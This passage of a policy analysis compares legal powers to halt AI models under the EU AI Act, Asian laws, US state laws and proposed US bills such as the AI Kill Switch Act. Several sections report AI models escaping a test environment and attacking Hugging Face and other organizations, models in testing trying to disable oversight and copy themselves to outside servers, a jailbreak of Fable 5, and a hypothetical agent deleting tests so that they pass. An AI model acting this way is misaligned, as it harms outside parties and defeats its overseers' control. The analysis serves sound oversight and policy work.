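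The case against calling it licensing is that no rule requires a developer to ask permission, and by mid-July Commerce was known to have sent such a letter to only one frontier AI company. OpenAI agreed to a short delay, much as companies agree to recalls that the FDA recommends. The comparison fails in one respect, because USPlabs could read the standard the FDA would have to meet before ordering a recall, while an AI developer can't read the tests that would make its model "covered" or find out in advance what would prompt a letter.

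For any company near the frontier, the arrangement now works much like a licence. But a licence usually gives its holder some protection, because the agency has to justify revoking it. Anthropic says the government tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, and that approval lasted three days. The pressure on other developers also depends on a legal theory that no judge has examined. A company with less to lose than Anthropic could refuse to cooperate and make Commerce defend that theory in court.

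## What power to halt AI do laws already in force give?

The European Union has the most detailed law in force for taking AI off the market. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies which officials can require measures such as withdrawal and recall, and gives companies a right to respond. South Korea, Vietnam and China have shorter provisions. California and New York require frontier developers to report dangerous incidents but do not let an official stop a model.

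The AI Act separates AI systems, the products people use, from general-purpose AI models, on which firms build those products. National authorities oversee most systems. Under Article 88, the European Commission alone oversees the models, through its AI Office.

### Product law applied to AI

The EU's AI Act treats a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, much as EU law treats a toy or a machine. Before sale, the provider must meet the Act's requirements, attach the CE mark and register the system. National authorities then police the market. If the mark, the registration or the technical documents are missing and the provider does not fix this, Article 83 requires the authority to restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled. Officials need not show that the system is dangerous, as with an unregistered weedkiller in the United States.

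The EU AI Act takes its definition of a risky product from the EU's general market surveillance law and extends it to cover harm to fundamental rights. Software that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity can therefore count as a risk even if it injures nobody.

The Act also widens the meaning of "recall" beyond getting a product back from consumers to include taking an AI system out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted chatbot could therefore carry out a recall by switching it off. Because the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, removing an open-weight system from a website and asking users to delete their copies could arguably count as a recall even if most copies kept running. The Act lets the Commission ask for the recall of a model but defines recall only for systems, so a developer of open weights could dispute how much it has to do.

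Providers must also act without an order. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and the organizations using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. This duty applies even if no one has been injured. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These requirements will not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems on the Act's own list, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

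### How a national authority stops a system

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out a procedure for national authorities under the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppose a small company sells an app that "undresses" people in photographs, built on another firm's model. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems intended for this purpose. If a Spanish authority has sufficient reason to suspect that the app presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the app complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the app within a period it sets, of no more than 15 working days.

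If the company does nothing, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the app in Spain or having it recalled there. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have 30 days to object because the case concerns a banned practice, rather than the three months allowed for other breaches. If nobody objects, the Spanish measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the app in their own markets. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, within 60 days for a banned practice and six months for other breaches.

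The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts, but in an urgent case officials can act first and hear from the company afterwards. The company can also challenge the decision in a national court.

The authority can normally act only if a system both poses a risk and breaches the Act. But if a high-risk system complies with every rule and is still dangerous, the authority can require the provider to remove the risk, much as NHTSA can order a recall of a defective car that meets all federal standards.

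The procedure covers systems that pose a risk and are also high-risk, banned, or in breach of the Act's transparency rules, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. That leaves out much of what people use. The chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations is probably not high-risk if its maker sells it as a general assistant. It could tell every user that it is a machine, comply with the transparency rules and still give the advice.

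### What the 2026 changes did

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply that August. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards and many of the national authorities were behind schedule. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules officials can enforce now, chiefly those on general-purpose models, banned practices and transparency. Until December 2027, national authorities therefore have the power to recall an AI system, but few rules are in force whose breach would trigger a recall.

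The same regulation moved responsibility for some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT is in the first group, and Grok, as a feature of X, is in the second.

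If Grok began producing sexualized images of real people again, an Italian authority could not use the AI Act to block it. It would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office could take up to four months to say whether it would act. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice. Italy's privacy authority might still have a case under data protection law.

For the systems it oversees, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to give it access to the system. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It can then issue a binding decision ordering the company to comply within a reasonable period, and it can use the general market surveillance powers, which include withdrawal and recall. Before it restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's national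 authority.

A company can end the case earlier by offering commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding, and the office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or supplied misleading information, or if the facts change materially. The office must publish the decision and the company's name. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also restored the two Anthropic models partly in return for promises, but he relied on a letter, without any such procedure.

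On the usual reading of the text, a company that disobeys can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, defying an order for 100 days would cost about 1.4% of a year's turnover. The penalties would take 219 days to reach 3%, the maximum one-off fine for most breaches. A company could decide that a profitable product was worth the penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

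### The power over models

The Commission's power to halt a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which is only three paragraphs long. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to do any of the following:

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it

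Systemic risks are risks that come with the most capable models and could spread widely, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. To evaluate a model, the Commission can ask for API access or the source code.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but oddly the article requires no separate finding for withdrawal or recall, the strongest measures. A court would probably still expect at least a breach of the Act or a well-supported risk, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. A provider asked to withdraw a model over a fault that a new filter would fix would have a good argument that the request was disproportionate.

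The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with its request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The new daily penalties apply to AI systems, and the regulation doesn't extend them to a provider that refuses to withdraw a model.

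Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. According to the recital on this power, model providers have the same right to respond as other companies under EU product law. They can also sue in the EU's courts, which review acts with binding legal effects. An Article 93 request should count as such an act because ignoring it risks a fine, though no court has yet ruled on one. Suing doesn't automatically suspend the measure, so the provider would have to ask the court for that too.

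Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission and has no emergency procedure. By contrast, the FDA must offer a hearing within 10 days of stopping a medical device, and the FAA can ground an aircraft type the same day. If a model were helping attackers break into hospitals, the Commission could shorten the hearing because of the urgency, but it would still have to rely on the provider to switch the model off under threat of a fine.

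### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026 and has so far used them to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site.

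The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first round of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

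On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not publicly asked any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

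### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't reach these incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. The article on Huxiu calls this a structural gap, since most of a provider's duties begin when it puts a model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

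Andrš argues that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is outside the Act, and parts of the text support this. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. A recital suggests that a provider can treat its own model as purely internal only if it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. People whose data sat on a hacked server could argue that the model affected their rights. According to Stanciuc, the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

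The research exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, so an accidental escape doesn't fit the definition.

The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on sale when its provider tested it, because the exclusion is for work done before release. For a model that has never been released outside the company, the opposing lawyers' reading of the definitions is more natural. The exclusion also matters for science, because without it a university team training a small model could face the same paperwork as a commercial provider.

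Even if the Commission wins that argument, recall would be the wrong remedy, because a company can't withdraw a model it never put on the market or recall one that nobody outside the company received. The Commission could ask for better containment as a way to reduce systemic risk, but Article 93 doesn't expressly let it tell a company to stop running a model on its own computers. Product law offers little help either, because a defective prototype normally stays in the factory.

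### South Korea, Vietnam and China

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that the laws of South Korea and Vietnam also treat AI as a product and regulate its safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. After an investigation, the science minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The order applies to the violation, so a company that failed to label AI-generated images could comply by adding labels. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would lose more from an hour's outage, so compliance depends on the company's concern for its reputation.

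Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, ties the power to stop a system more closely to harm. After a serious incident, the developer and the provider must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also require a suspension, a withdrawal or a new assessment when they consider it necessary. The law would cover the chatbot's medical errors more easily than the EU's Article 79 if the errors amounted to a serious incident.

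China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. If a company breaks the rules and no other law sets the penalty, officials can warn it and order a correction. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. For services offered from abroad, the internet regulator can have other bodies block access by technical means.

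The Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies that only develop or use the technology internally. An AI system's escape from a test environment would therefore raise the same question as in Europe, though Chinese officials could use the country's cybersecurity laws. The power to suspend a service is broad because much of the law concerns content, and officials decide what content is illegal. They could use it to stop a dangerous chatbot or one that discusses a banned political subject.

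### Incident reports in the EU, California and New York

Officials can halt a model only if they learn that something has gone wrong. Since August 2025 the EU has required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which many providers use to show that they comply, sets deadlines by severity, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty once the postponed rules for those systems apply.

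California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027.

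California defines an incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require harm, such as an injury caused by stolen weights or a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report it under this law only if it fell into the fourth category. In the EU, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable under the code even if it injures no one.

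Neither state law lets an official halt a model. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report an incident. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, which it attributes to weak support among the companies and groups consulted. Congress is considering stronger powers.

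The states can still use reports to warn the public or alert a federal agency. Their laws therefore do roughly what section 15(b) does for household products, but they don't give the states power to order a recall.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: stop a risky AI system | Risk plus a breach of the Act; for high-risk systems, risk alone can be enough | National authority | Right to respond, then national courts | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
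| EU: stop a system run by a model's developer or a very large platform | Breach of the Act | AI Office | Right to respond, then EU courts | In force since summer 2026 |
| EU: restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Right to respond, then EU courts | Requests for information only |
| South Korea: order to stop or correct a violation | Breach of the AI Basic Act | Science minister | Administrative courts | Fines on hold for at least the first year |
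| Vietnam: suspend or withdraw a system | Serious incident | State authorities | Complaint or administrative lawsuit | In force since March 2026 |
| China: suspend a service | Refusal to correct a breach, or a serious breach | Internet regulator and other agencies | Administrative review or lawsuit | Mass removals in 2025, partly under these rules |
| California and New York | No power to halt | Courts can impose penalties | Ordinary appeal | New York's law starts in January 2027 |

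## How would the proposed AI shutdown powers work?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, restrict or switch off an AI system after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. In late November it was still before the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

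### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The developer's actual spending does not matter, so the same prices apply to a company that trains on its own chips. For the Act to apply, the company must also offer the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

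The revenue test is ambiguous in a way that could decide whether the bill applies to new models at all. The $500 million must come from "such technology". If that phrase means the individual model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 on the day of the June order, because Anthropic had released it three days earlier and it had earned nothing in 2025. Many models would come under the law only in the year after their release, when their replacements may already be on sale. If the phrase means all of a company's large AI systems together, the bill would cover a new model from its first day. Broadband Breakfast's summary takes the phrase to mean the individual model.

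The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and could use those updates to remove the ambiguity.

The bill also covers companies that run a system built on someone else's model. A cloud company that sells access to Claude could therefore receive its own order. But the same revenue test would apply, so smaller hosts could be exempt.

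### What an order could require

Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing answers, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. That is slow for an emergency, because a department that relied on these reports could learn of a loss of control two weeks after the company did.

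When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of milder measures to try before a shutdown. The company might slow the model, give it fewer processors, disable one capability (such as the medical chatbot's answers about health), or move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

"Deployment corrections" is also the title of a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. They drew on cybersecurity incident response to describe a similar range of measures, from limits on individual users to full removal from the market. They advised developers to prepare the measures in advance, assign staff to them and tell business customers that access might change without much notice. Developers have commercial reasons to hesitate, since restrictions annoy paying customers, and the bill would add an official who can require restrictions.

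The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to verify compliance itself, by audit, inspection or forensic review. In June, by contrast, officials had no procedure for confirming that Anthropic had switched its models off.

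The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. Suppose the order arrives at 9 a.m. on a Monday:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Last moment to ask the Secretary to reconsider |
| The following Monday, 9 a.m. | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on a request made at the last moment; silence counts as refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it |

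The silence rule also helps the company. Courts often decline to hear a case while an agency is still reconsidering its decision, so without the rule the department could delay a lawsuit by never answering. The D.C. Circuit could also suspend an order while it considered the case, as it did for Juul within a day.

The first week is the weaker part, because the company would be asking the same Secretary who issued the order to change it, and the bill doesn't guarantee a hearing. Courts expect a prompt hearing after an order like this, so a judge might doubt that a written request to that official is enough.

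A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The department would have to offer a hearing before imposing either penalty. The $20 million maximum is about two weeks' revenue for a company that barely met the revenue test, but about nine hours' revenue for one that makes $20 billion a year. For the larger company, 100 days at that rate would cost 10% of a year's revenue, while the EU's daily penalties for AI systems would come to about 1.4% over the same period. The government could also go to court to enforce the order.

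Another clause could undermine the penalties by excusing any violation that results from "a technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause makes no exception for emergency orders. If a company tried to shut down a model but a software bug made the mechanism fail, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix the bug without penalty. The department would probably reply that the clause is meant for paperwork errors, but the text doesn't limit it to those.

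The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. The FAA's 2019 order grounding the 737 MAX had neither, but the FAA could rely on its existing certification standards. CISA would have no such standards for AI models unless it wrote them.

### Four kinds of covered incident

The bill defines a covered incident as any of these, outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

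- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

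Only the second of these requires harm, so the trigger is very hard to meet for accidents and very easy to meet for misbehavior. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a Secretary who read the definition literally could find a loss of control. The proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown, but the company would still have to report the incident, and a large provider might see thousands of such incidents a day.

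The medical chatbot poses the opposite difficulty. If one in a thousand of its 200 daily dangerous answers proved fatal, the tenth death would come after about 50 days. The company would argue that each conversation is separate conduct and that no single one killed ten people. Even if the Secretary could add up the deaths, someone would have to trace each death to the chatbot.

### The June jailbreak

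Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the June order against Anthropic. It said the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the bill "addresses the problems" in that case (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But based on the public evidence, no covered incident occurred in June.

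The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software flaws. Nobody interfered with a shutdown, and nobody died or lost $100 million. No one has reported that Fable 5 hid anything from a monitor. It did what its users asked, so it was not pursuing a goal of its own. The definition of loss of control mentions a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, but here people got around the restrictions. The researchers' work may also have counted as structured testing, which the bill excludes.

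The other reported reason for the June order was a suspicion that a Chinese organization had used Mythos. That does not fit the definition either, because it concerns who had access to the model rather than how the model behaved.

Supporters have described the power more broadly than the bill defines it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the same release that the government could act "when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in the passage about the milder measures that companies should be equipped to take. The emergency power applies once an incident has happened, whereas the FDA can stop a medical device before anyone is hurt.

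One provision might let officials act earlier. It requires companies to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of law or the company's own terms. It does not require them to do so on request, but if CISA's rules did, the Secretary could cut off particular users without an incident, an emergency order or the appeal that goes with one.

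The bill also does not change export law, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have sent the same letter in June if Congress had passed the bill a year earlier.

### The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was running on its models and called the incident "unprecedented". The models had escaped during an internal test of their hacking ability. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that they attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines. The European Commission has also asked OpenAI about the breach.

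OpenAI said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that had not been released. OpenAI promised stronger protections around future training and testing, and said it would keep reviewing the incident with Hugging Face.

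Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident as a reason for it, but they had not drafted it in response. The text is stamped 13 July, and Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the lawmakers added the incident as an example when they announced the bill. That probably explains why the bill fits the incident poorly.

The exclusion for testing is the main obstacle. OpenAI could point out that the whole episode took place during an internal evaluation, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". A test stops being controlled when the model leaves its environment and attacks a company that never agreed to take part. The department has the better argument about red-teaming, but OpenAI could still rely on the undefined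 phrase.

OpenAI could also dispute whether the models pursued an unintended goal. The test required them to break into systems, so they arguably pursued the intended goal against the wrong target. The department would reply that the bill's examples of loss of control include subverting a monitoring mechanism and changing safety restrictions without permission. Whether escaping the test environment amounted to either depends on how the models got out.

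Even with a clear finding that an incident had occurred, the Secretary might have had power only over GPT-5.6 Sol and not the unreleased model. The bill covers technology that a company makes available to third parties, and nobody outside OpenAI could use the unreleased model.

There is good reason to exclude tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, said that advanced models in controlled testing had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Without an exclusion, every such result would be a covered incident, and a company that tested thoroughly would look worse than one that barely tested. Congress could protect companies that test thoroughly and still cover the July incident by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer whose owner has not consented to the test.

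An order would also have done little to stop the attack, because the company could end its own test as soon as it noticed. The order would have been more useful afterwards, since OpenAI would have had to preserve its records and let the department inspect them.

### A harmful open-weight model

Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and publishes the weights. Six months later, criminals use a copy to shut down hospital computers, and 12 patients die. The deaths probably meet the definition of a covered incident, because the developer did not intend the model to be used that way. But the Secretary may have no company to send an order to.

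The bill applies to companies that offer a system "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a file that anyone can download is not obviously similar to either. The developer may also have earned little from a model it gave away. A host that earned $500 million from running the model would qualify. An order would stop use on the host's servers, but any copy that criminals had downloaded would keep working.

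CISA could try to close this gap when updating the definitions, since the bill tells it to consider how companies make weights available. But every covered company must be able to shut down its technology, and nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. Extending this duty to downloaded copies would therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the largest models. If the duty covered only the copies a developer runs itself, it would be easy to meet but would not address the danger from downloaded copies.

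The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 cost far less than $100 million to train, so the bill would not cover it under any of these readings.

### Other bills in Congress

Three broader proposals would put the power to halt AI systems in the Commerce Department. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a new regulator there, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

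| Proposal | When officials could stop a model | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | July bill in committee; sponsor outlined a revision in November |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, by refusing approval | New regulator in Commerce | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
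| SAFE AI Act | Before release, or in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Discussion draft published on 2 December |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest halting clause of the three. According to a summary of the July version by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination, with a 72-hour referral to an independent auditor. The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

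This trigger applies to future harm, so it fits the June case better than the Kill Switch Act's trigger does. Officials would have had to explain in writing why the jailbreak was that dangerous, and an independent auditor could have disagreed. The clause would also cover OpenAI's unreleased model, because it applies to internal use. The department would still have to show that the danger was imminent and could reach the $1 billion scale, which the attack on Hugging Face did not obviously do.

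Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the July bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and four other members from both parties. It would have barred states from adding certain new obligations on AI developers. Trahan's November outline would instead keep state laws that give people stronger protection, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised act as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. A regulator without such standards may find it harder to explain why a particular model is too dangerous.

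Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would formalize the informal arrangement in place since June and add a legal decision that the company could see and contest. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organizations to examine the models.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Sara Jacobs, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, also promised "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take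 18 months to begin. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without the standards and testing staff meant to inform the decision.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican supports it. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators had also been working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

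### California's SB 1047 and a British amendment

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required an off switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It also applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, of the model itself and of any versions of it under their control. Supporters of open-weight models had complained, fearing that they would have to switch off copies they could not reach, so lawmakers limited the duty to versions the developer controlled.

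Besides requiring a shutdown switch, the bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Newsom accepted that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. A small model that controls a power station could be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails.

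The same objection applies to the Kill Switch Act's $100 million test, though CISA could revise that test each year. After the veto, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

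In Britain, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a shutdown power to a law about the security of essential services. The bill would bring large data centres under those security rules. A power aimed at data centres could shut down an open-weight model running on rented servers even when regulators could not reach its developer, but it could also cut off other customers using the same machines.

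### Arguments about a government off switch

One objection is that a switch able to stop a model used by millions of people would attract attackers. A hostile government could trigger it to cause an outage without breaking the model. However, these switches already exist. Anthropic turned off two models within five hours in June, and every large provider routinely retires models. The bill would not give the department its own switch, since company staff would carry out the order.

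The bill poorly addresses the remaining risk of a forged order or a corrupt employee. CISA would have to write a mandatory shutdown rule for companies within 90 days, but would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. The standards could appear three months after the rule they are supposed to help companies follow.

A genuine order could also do damage. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' capabilities, but the clause on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to weigh that risk before issuing one. The order need only be proportionate to the incident, so a Secretary could comply with the text and still overlook a hospital that depends on the model.

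Political abuse is the objection with the most recent evidence, because critics suspect that hostility toward Anthropic influenced the June order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favoring particular companies. In October the company proposed a bill. It would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A single agency would spare companies from conflicting orders, but Commerce also sent the June letter, so the safeguards would matter more than the choice of agency.

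OpenAI's June proposal did not let the government's evaluators block a model. It relied more on making companies liable for severe harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal stated liability as a single principle and left out the workable standard that the rest depended on. Liability also works slowly, as the GM ignition switch case showed, and a lawsuit after an attack doesn't shut down the AI system.

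The Kill Switch Act has some protection against abuse, since the Secretary must find that a defined incident has happened, report the decision to Congress and defend it in the D.C. Circuit. But the officials the Secretary must consult all serve the same president, the report to Congress has no deadline, and the bill doesn't require the order to be made public. The definition of loss of control is also loose enough that an official looking for a reason to act against a company might find one in that company's incident reports.

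Supporters can fairly answer that officials halted two models without any of these limits, so a statute with defined triggers would be an improvement. That argument is strong only if the new law replaces the methods officials used before. As written, the bill would add a more limited power but leave the government free to use export controls whenever those limits prevented a shutdown.

Critics also point out that the Kill Switch Act misses open models. Lieu's reply, in effect, is that the urgent cases involve closed ones. He told CNBC in August that advanced "closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies, in an interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). That is a good reason to start with hosted models, where an order can work. O'Brien, Ee and Williams left open models out of their framework in 2023 because nobody could enforce the restrictions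 on them. But in the next few years, an ability that only closed models have today may appear in a model that anyone can download.
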